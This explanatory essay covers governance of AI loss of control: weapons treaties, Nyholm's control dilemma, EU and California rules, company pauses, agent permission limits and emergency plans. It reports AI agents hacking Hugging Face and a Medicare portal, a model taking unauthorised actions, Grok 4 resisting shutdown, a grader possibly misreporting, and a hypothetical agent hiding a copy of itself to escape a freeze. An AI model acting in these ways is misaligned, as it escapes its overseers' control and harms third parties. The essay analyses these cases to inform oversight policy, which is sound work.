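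Limits on autonomy would also be hard to enforce, because the difference between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may be a software update, which an inspector could not see by looking at the drone. Supporters can reply that many laws of war depend on investigation after the event, and that governments still find them worth having. Breaking a limit on duration or area would also leave some evidence, since investigators can find out where a drone was and when.

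Supporters do not have to wait for agreement. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a majority of the treaty's members, at least 65, can call a negotiating conference open to every state. If the campaign's count of 98 is roughly right, supporters may have enough votes. Governments took a similar route when they banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. That treaty greatly reduced the use of mines, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, probably sooner, if the states most likely to use them stayed out.

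### Controlling something that looks like a person

Nyholm questions an assumption in the debates about cars and weapons, that more control is better and its only drawback is a loss of speed or usefulness. He sets out five dimensions of control and argues that its value depends on who is controlling whom or what.

People value control over machines mainly because it keeps people safe. They often value self-control for its own sake, as part of virtue or dignity. But they regard one adult's complete control over another as wrong in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. Nyholm thinks it may be morally troubling to want complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person, because such control represents something that would be wrong to do to a person.

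Nyholm locates the problem in what the robot symbolises, so his argument does not depend on robots having feelings. He doubts that they will ever have minds like ours. His example is Erica, a robot that the Japanese researcher Hiroshi Ishiguro built to look like a woman. Ishiguro has also built a copy of himself, and Nyholm finds Ishiguro's complete control over that robot less troubling, since it could count as a kind of self-control. Most people would probably be uncomfortable if a company built a copy of them and sold the right to control it.

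Nyholm calls this a control dilemma. Losing control of a humanoid robot may be dangerous, but keeping complete control of it may be distasteful or worse. He suggests avoiding humanoids unless there is a strong reason for the human shape, as with Kaspar, a robot that therapists have tried with autistic children. Otherwise, he prefers machines that people can treat as extensions of their own agency. A military unit that keeps its AI systems under control, for instance, is exercising a form of self-control, which Nyholm would count as a virtue.

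The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied in *Two Remarks on the New AI Control Problem*. She suggests replacing complete control with considerable control, which may be all that safety requires. She also denies that controlling another person is wrong by default. Considerable control can be acceptable, or even desirable, when one person acts on another's behalf or answers for what the other does. An employer who is liable for a driver's accidents, for example, may reasonably tell him which route to take and when to rest. If considerable control over a real person is often acceptable, control over a robot cannot be wrong merely because it represents such control.

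Vacek's reply works well for ordinary supervision, but less well for the power to switch a robot off, wipe its memory or rewrite its aims. Employers may not do anything like this to a driver, and these powers matter most for safety. Nyholm could therefore say that the most important kinds of control also have the worst symbolism. Even so, preventing an injury matters far more than avoiding bad symbolism. If a humanoid is about to kick a child, nobody should hesitate to stop it because of what stopping it might represent.

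### Control for whom?

Nyholm's question about who is controlling whom applies to machines of any shape. A perfectly obedient robot does whatever its controller wants, so perfect control protects the public only to the extent that the controller chooses to protect them.

Governments that want to use force against their own people have always needed others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A unit of perfectly controlled robots would not have refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), warning that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a small group would otherwise need. Kulveit and co-authors also worry that those in power could stop depending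 on people, but in their account this happens gradually and nobody has to plan it.

One response is to build machines that refuse illegal orders. But such a machine can misjudge which orders are legal, and if it may disobey for good reasons, people will find it harder to tell when it is malfunctioning. It would help to build robots that can refuse an order but don't resist being switched off. If a robot declines to attack a crowd but still lets people switch it off, they keep the control that prevents accidents.

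People can have the power to stop a machine without having the power to command it. In a well-run warehouse, anyone near a robot may press its emergency stop button, but only the supervisor can tell it where to go. An army could not let everyone stop its robots, because the enemy would use that power too. But a country could require officials from separate institutions, such as a court and the legislature, to agree before armed robots operate on its own streets.

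## What do governments and developers do to keep general-purpose AI under control?

Most measures for keeping general-purpose AI under control depend on the developer, who tests the model, limits what it may do and reports what goes wrong. This is because a developer can train a model in private and start using it on its own computers the same day. An army, by contrast, has to buy armed robots before it can use them, which gives a court or a legislature a chance to step in. Governments have begun to require some of these measures from AI developers, but they do little of the checking themselves.

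### What the EU requires before release

The EU AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice gives them one accepted way to do this. Companies that follow it must always examine loss of control, along with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they go through these steps:

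1. The company defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of its models has reached, and forecasts when its models will pass the highest tier so far.
2. It writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm, and tests the model for the abilities and tendencies involved.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for mistakes such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do.
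4. If the risk is acceptable, it may go ahead. If not, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess it again.
5. By the day of release, it sends a report explaining its decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

The company decides how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could get the same test results, reach opposite decisions and both comply. The report makes the decision easier to question, since it has to include the findings of independent evaluators or justify their absence. It also has to include five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test, so the company can't send only flattering ones. But five examples reveal little about rare behaviour. If a model resists correction in 1% of runs, there is a 95% chance that none of the five will show it, though the AI Office can ask for more.

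The Code is voluntary, but a company that rejects it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine a model and order its recall. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether any of these measures prevents a loss of control.

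### A person who can say no

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants or keeping the electricity supply safe. A general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself, but a product that uses one can be. The designers of such a product must make it possible for the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot abnormal behaviour;
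- interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to the temptation to trust it too much;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button, or something similar, that leaves it in a safe state.

The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the training and authority to do it.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design, although those intended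 for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore buy a system in November 2027 and run it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

For most high-risk systems, the manufacturer will certify its own compliance, and public authorities can investigate afterwards. Those authorities will be able to check more easily that a stop button exists than that anyone will press it in time. In 2022, the scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight described in such policies. Warning overseers that they tend to trust machines too much may help a little, but it doesn't give them more time or a better view of what the machine is doing.

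### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Nobody knows how to measure loss of control directly, so companies use certain abilities as warning signs, especially the ability to do AI research. A model that can do this could speed up the development of its successors, and would probably have access to its developer's own systems. Stix and colleagues compared two of the thresholds in use in 2025. A model met Anthropic's threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It met Google DeepMind's if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A company can test for the first ability before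 it puts a model to work, but the second threshold is met only after AI progress has already sped up.

Stix and colleagues also point out that these thresholds usually concern one ability at a time. A model just below the thresholds for both deception and hacking might be more dangerous than a model that exceeds one threshold but is hopeless at the other skill.

A company can rewrite its own framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change publicly. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The law lets each company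 set the thresholds in its framework, so a company that sets them high has less to comply with.

### Two decisions to wait

In autumn 2026, two companies each held back a model. One was OpenAI, which dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

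The decision is good evidence that internal tests can change a company's commercial plans. It gives outsiders weaker evidence of how reliable the tests are, because OpenAI both ran them and decided what counted as a pass. Cancelling a release also doesn't reduce the risks of running a model inside the company, where several of OpenAI's incidents began.

Anthropic's delay came earlier, at pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. The main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays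 next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work such as alignment.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. If a model helps build its successor, it could pass on a fault before anyone has found it. The wait gives researchers time to look for faults, but some may take longer than two weeks to appear.

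Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

Both assessments can be right, because a delay can be a serious setback for one company and still hardly change when the world first faces a danger. Suppose Anthropic would have been the first to build a model with some dangerous ability, and a rival would have followed three days later. However long Anthropic waited, the ability would arrive at most three days later. The six-week delay is also meant to give Anthropic time to make its own model safer or harder to steal. The forecasters' figure leaves out that benefit, which wouldn't depend on what rivals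 do.

Both companies had already paused some training that summer, but only after something went wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI stopped for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI then introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Like the watchdog timer on a robot, this works even if nobody responds. But an agent that can make a payment in seconds can do a lot in half an hour. Anthropic's version blocks suspicious actions immediately and then alerts a person.

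Nobody could have forced either company to take these steps, and no outside body has to confirm that a pause took place, but both invited METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review their incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses a good first step but wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. More than 1,100 employees of four leading companies had asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing down. Government help matters because rivals that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, and each would need a way to check that the others were not cheating.

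### Limiting what an agent can do

Once a model is in use, the customer also has some control over the risk. Stix and colleagues argue that since nobody knows which abilities would make a loss of control possible, people should concentrate on what they can already limit:

- *deployment context*, meaning the task and the setting in which a system performs it;
- *affordances*, meaning the resources and connections through which it can affect the world;
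- *permissions*, meaning what it may do with them.

They work through an agent that manages an email inbox. An agent that plans repairs for an electricity company makes a harder case.

The company should first ask whether the context is high-stakes, which Stix and colleagues define as one where a malfunction could cause severe harm and spread before people can respond. They judge the setting and the task together. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps it choose targets. A simple calculation shows that scheduling repairs is closer in danger to choosing targets, although it sounds more like transcribing documents.

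Suppose three power lines supply a city, each able to carry 100 megawatts, and the city uses 180 megawatts on a winter evening. If one line fails, the other two can carry 200, so the lights stay on. But if the agent has taken one line out of service for repairs and another fails, the last line has to carry all 180, so it overloads and shuts down too. On a spring night, when the city uses 90 megawatts, the same repair would be safe. An agent that tries to keep overtime pay low might choose the winter evening because a crew is free then, and so could help cause a blackout without operating any switches itself.

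Next, the company should go through everything the agent might use, remove what it does not need and limit the rest.

| What the agent might use | Does it need it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment records | Yes | It can read them but not edit them, so it cannot mark an overdue inspection as done |
| Weather and demand forecasts | Yes | It receives a daily file instead of internet access |
| Crews' calendars | Yes | It sees which hours are free, but not why the others are taken |
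| Repair schedule | Yes | It proposes changes, and a planner approves them |
| Switches that disconnect lines | No | It has no connection to them |
| User accounts and passwords | No | It cannot create accounts or extend its own access |

The company could also use a short program, separate from the agent, to reject any schedule under which a single failure would black out the city. This would catch a bad schedule whether it came from misalignment or from an ordinary mistake in the data.

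The weakest point is probably the planner. If the agent proposes 200 changes a week and each takes three minutes to check, she needs ten hours. If she has only two hours, she will approve most of them unread. The company might do better to let the agent reschedule minor jobs, such as painting pylons, without her approval, so that she can concentrate on repairs that take a line out of service. It should also decide who may give the agent more access. Stix and colleagues warn that a capable future system might talk a poorly informed user into granting it, and a planner who is behind on her work would be easy to persuade. They want the whole review repeated whenever the risk changes, for example when the company switches to a more capable model.

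This advice is voluntary, and nobody checks whether it is followed. Computer security specialists have long used the same principle, called least privilege. No experiment has measured how much it reduces the risk of losing control of AI, but individual cases support it. The coding agent that deleted a live system at Amazon could not have done so without permission to delete it. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their systems' internet access after their agents misbehaved.

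European law may not require much more for such an agent. The Act's high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. But under the changes of July 2026, a system does not perform a safety function if it is intended only to improve efficiency or automate work, and its provider states what it is intended for. A provider that markets the scheduler as a way to save money could argue that Article 14 does not apply. A regulator could answer that a bad schedule endangers people however the scheduler is marketed.

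Stix and colleagues do not expect limits like these to last, because companies and armies gain by giving capable systems more access. They predict a "state of vulnerability", in which a single fault in a system with wide access could start a loss of control. They think society is highly likely to face such a threat eventually, but that conclusion depends heavily on the time span. A risk of 1% a year compounds to about 63% over a century, and 0.1% a year to about 10%. The yearly risk is not estimated, and limits on access could still be well worth having if they lower it. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Stix and colleagues would refuse to deploy AI whatever the benefits or safeguards.

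### Training a model to give up

A company can also try to build the right priorities into the model. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. If the scheduling agent could not fit in every repair before a deadline without leaving the city at risk, it would have to report that it had failed.

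This priority is aimed at the behaviour that Palisade Research found in its shutdown tests. But writing it down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, and Grok 4 usually resisted shutdown even under Palisade's strictest instruction. Training may work better than an instruction, but Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

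The code binds only Microsoft, which can change it. But because Microsoft has published it, outsiders will be able to test the models against it. They could give a model a hundred tasks that are impossible to finish within the rules and count how often it reports that it failed. They could also give it difficult but possible tasks to see whether it has learned to give up too easily, a fault that would drive customers to less cautious rivals.

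### When a developer has to report

If a model causes harm, the developer may have to tell a government. Under the EU Code, it has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

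California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

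Most of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 would probably have fallen outside this definition. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody. The AI grader that may not have reported its findings honestly comes closer, but someone would have to show that it made a catastrophe more likely. The EU's rules fit these incidents somewhat better, since the attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach.

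Both sets of deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident or, in the EU, has reason to suspect its model was involved. They do not speed up discovery, which took OpenAI months in several cases. SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting employees who report serious dangers. It is hard to tell how well the reporting works, because California keeps the reports confidential and will not publish its first anonymous summary until 2027.

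### Warning signs and emergency plans

Reports are more useful when someone combines them. The Institute for Security and Technology borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. Analysts list the signs they would expect and then record the ones they see. The institute's seven indicators for AI are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing a goal that made sense only in training, and gradual drift in behaviour after release.

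The institute combines these into six warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any of the indicators, and at level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. At level 5, controls have broken down, corrections do not work, and there is large-scale harm.

The institute published this scale in February 2026, and the incidents that followed are hard to place on it. OpenAI's agents were often still in training or testing, which suggests level 1, but they broke into real computers belonging to other people, which looks more like level 3. The scale separates the laboratory from the outside world, so it works badly when agents in the laboratory can reach the internet. Some indicators are also much more informative than others. Researchers have seen all seven in some form, so a government needs to know how often each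 occurs and how serious it is.

Someone also has to decide how to respond at each level. Somani and colleagues at RAND found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and companies had no consistent approach to escalating problems. They recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control, consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers, and that developers regularly rehearse their emergency procedures. California adopted versions of the reporting and whistleblower measures two months later. Agreement on a definition looks further off. A bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 would count any behavior contrary to a system's instructions as a loss of control, which would include the unrequested purchase by OpenAI's agent.

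Rehearsals can cheaply reveal gaps in preparation. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises with simulated incidents and concluded that policymakers know much less than developers about what a loss of control would involve. This finding is useful for planning training, but it is not evidence that trained officials would succeed in a real emergency.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of severity and different responses for accidental and adversarial losses of control. An accidental loss of control arises from the way systems interact and ends when someone breaks the connection between them. In an adversarial case, a system deliberately works against people and will adapt to whatever they try.

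| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system and using other AI against it |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks and emergency limits on computing | Shutting down networks and denying computing power, with other countries' help |
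| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries and disconnecting infrastructure at borders | Shutting down power and production, even at catastrophic cost |

Suppose scheduling agents at several electricity companies compete for the same repair crews. Each agent changes its plan in response to the others, so the crews keep moving and repair nothing. A circuit-breaker could freeze every schedule at the last version a person approved. Like the automatic trading pause in the Flash Crash, it would work even if nobody understood what had caused the problem.

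The same freeze might fail if one of the agents had planned for it, for example by hiding a copy of itself on another machine until the companies returned to normal. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to find and remove an adversarial system before they lift any restrictions. He accepts that this may be far harder than containing the system.

Responders may not know for hours or days which of the two columns their case belongs in. If they treat an accident as an attack, their response could do more damage than the accident, since shutting down a power grid also cuts off hospitals and water pumps. It would be sensible to start with measures that are easy to reverse, such as the freeze. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection, which failed in many of OpenAI's incidents. No government has to adopt his plan. The evidence for circuit-breakers comes from stock markets and nuclear reactors,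 where engineers know in advance which measurements should trigger them.

### China and the United Nations

China began checking AI services before release in 2023, earlier than the EU. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion. The rules are binding, and regulators can suspend a service. But the assessment mainly tests what a model says. Official guidance asks companies to test it with at least 2,000 questions, on subjects from subversion to discrimination, and to get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. A model that would disable its own off switch could easily pass. The rules also do not cover models that companies use only internally.

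Chinese authorities do take loss of control seriously in other documents. The national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI safety incidents, and a governance framework of September 2025 warns that AI could escape human control, though it does not bind developers. Little public evidence shows how officials in China or elsewhere would act if a developer lost control of a model.

The United Nations has taken a looser approach. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with the scientific panel that reported in July 2026. It scheduled the first meeting for Geneva that month and the next for New York in 2027. Governments, companies and researchers can use the meetings to compare their rules, and the chairs write a summary. The dialogue covers only civilian AI, and it cannot inspect a developer or impose a rule.

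| | Does it bind developers on loss of control? | Who checks? | Who can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for the most advanced models | Developers, then the AI Office | The AI Office can order a recall |
| California | Yes, for reporting and for following their own frameworks | The attorney general | Nobody under SB 53, which provides for fines |
| China | No, the binding rules are mainly about content | The internet regulator | The regulator can suspend a public service |
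| UN dialogue | No | Nobody | Nobody |

Even without powers, the dialogue could help slow AI development. When Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American developer stopped for a year, Chinese developers might catch up or overtake them, so a longer slowdown would need China's agreement and a way to verify it. The dialogue gets the two governments talking, but they would have to negotiate any inspections separately.
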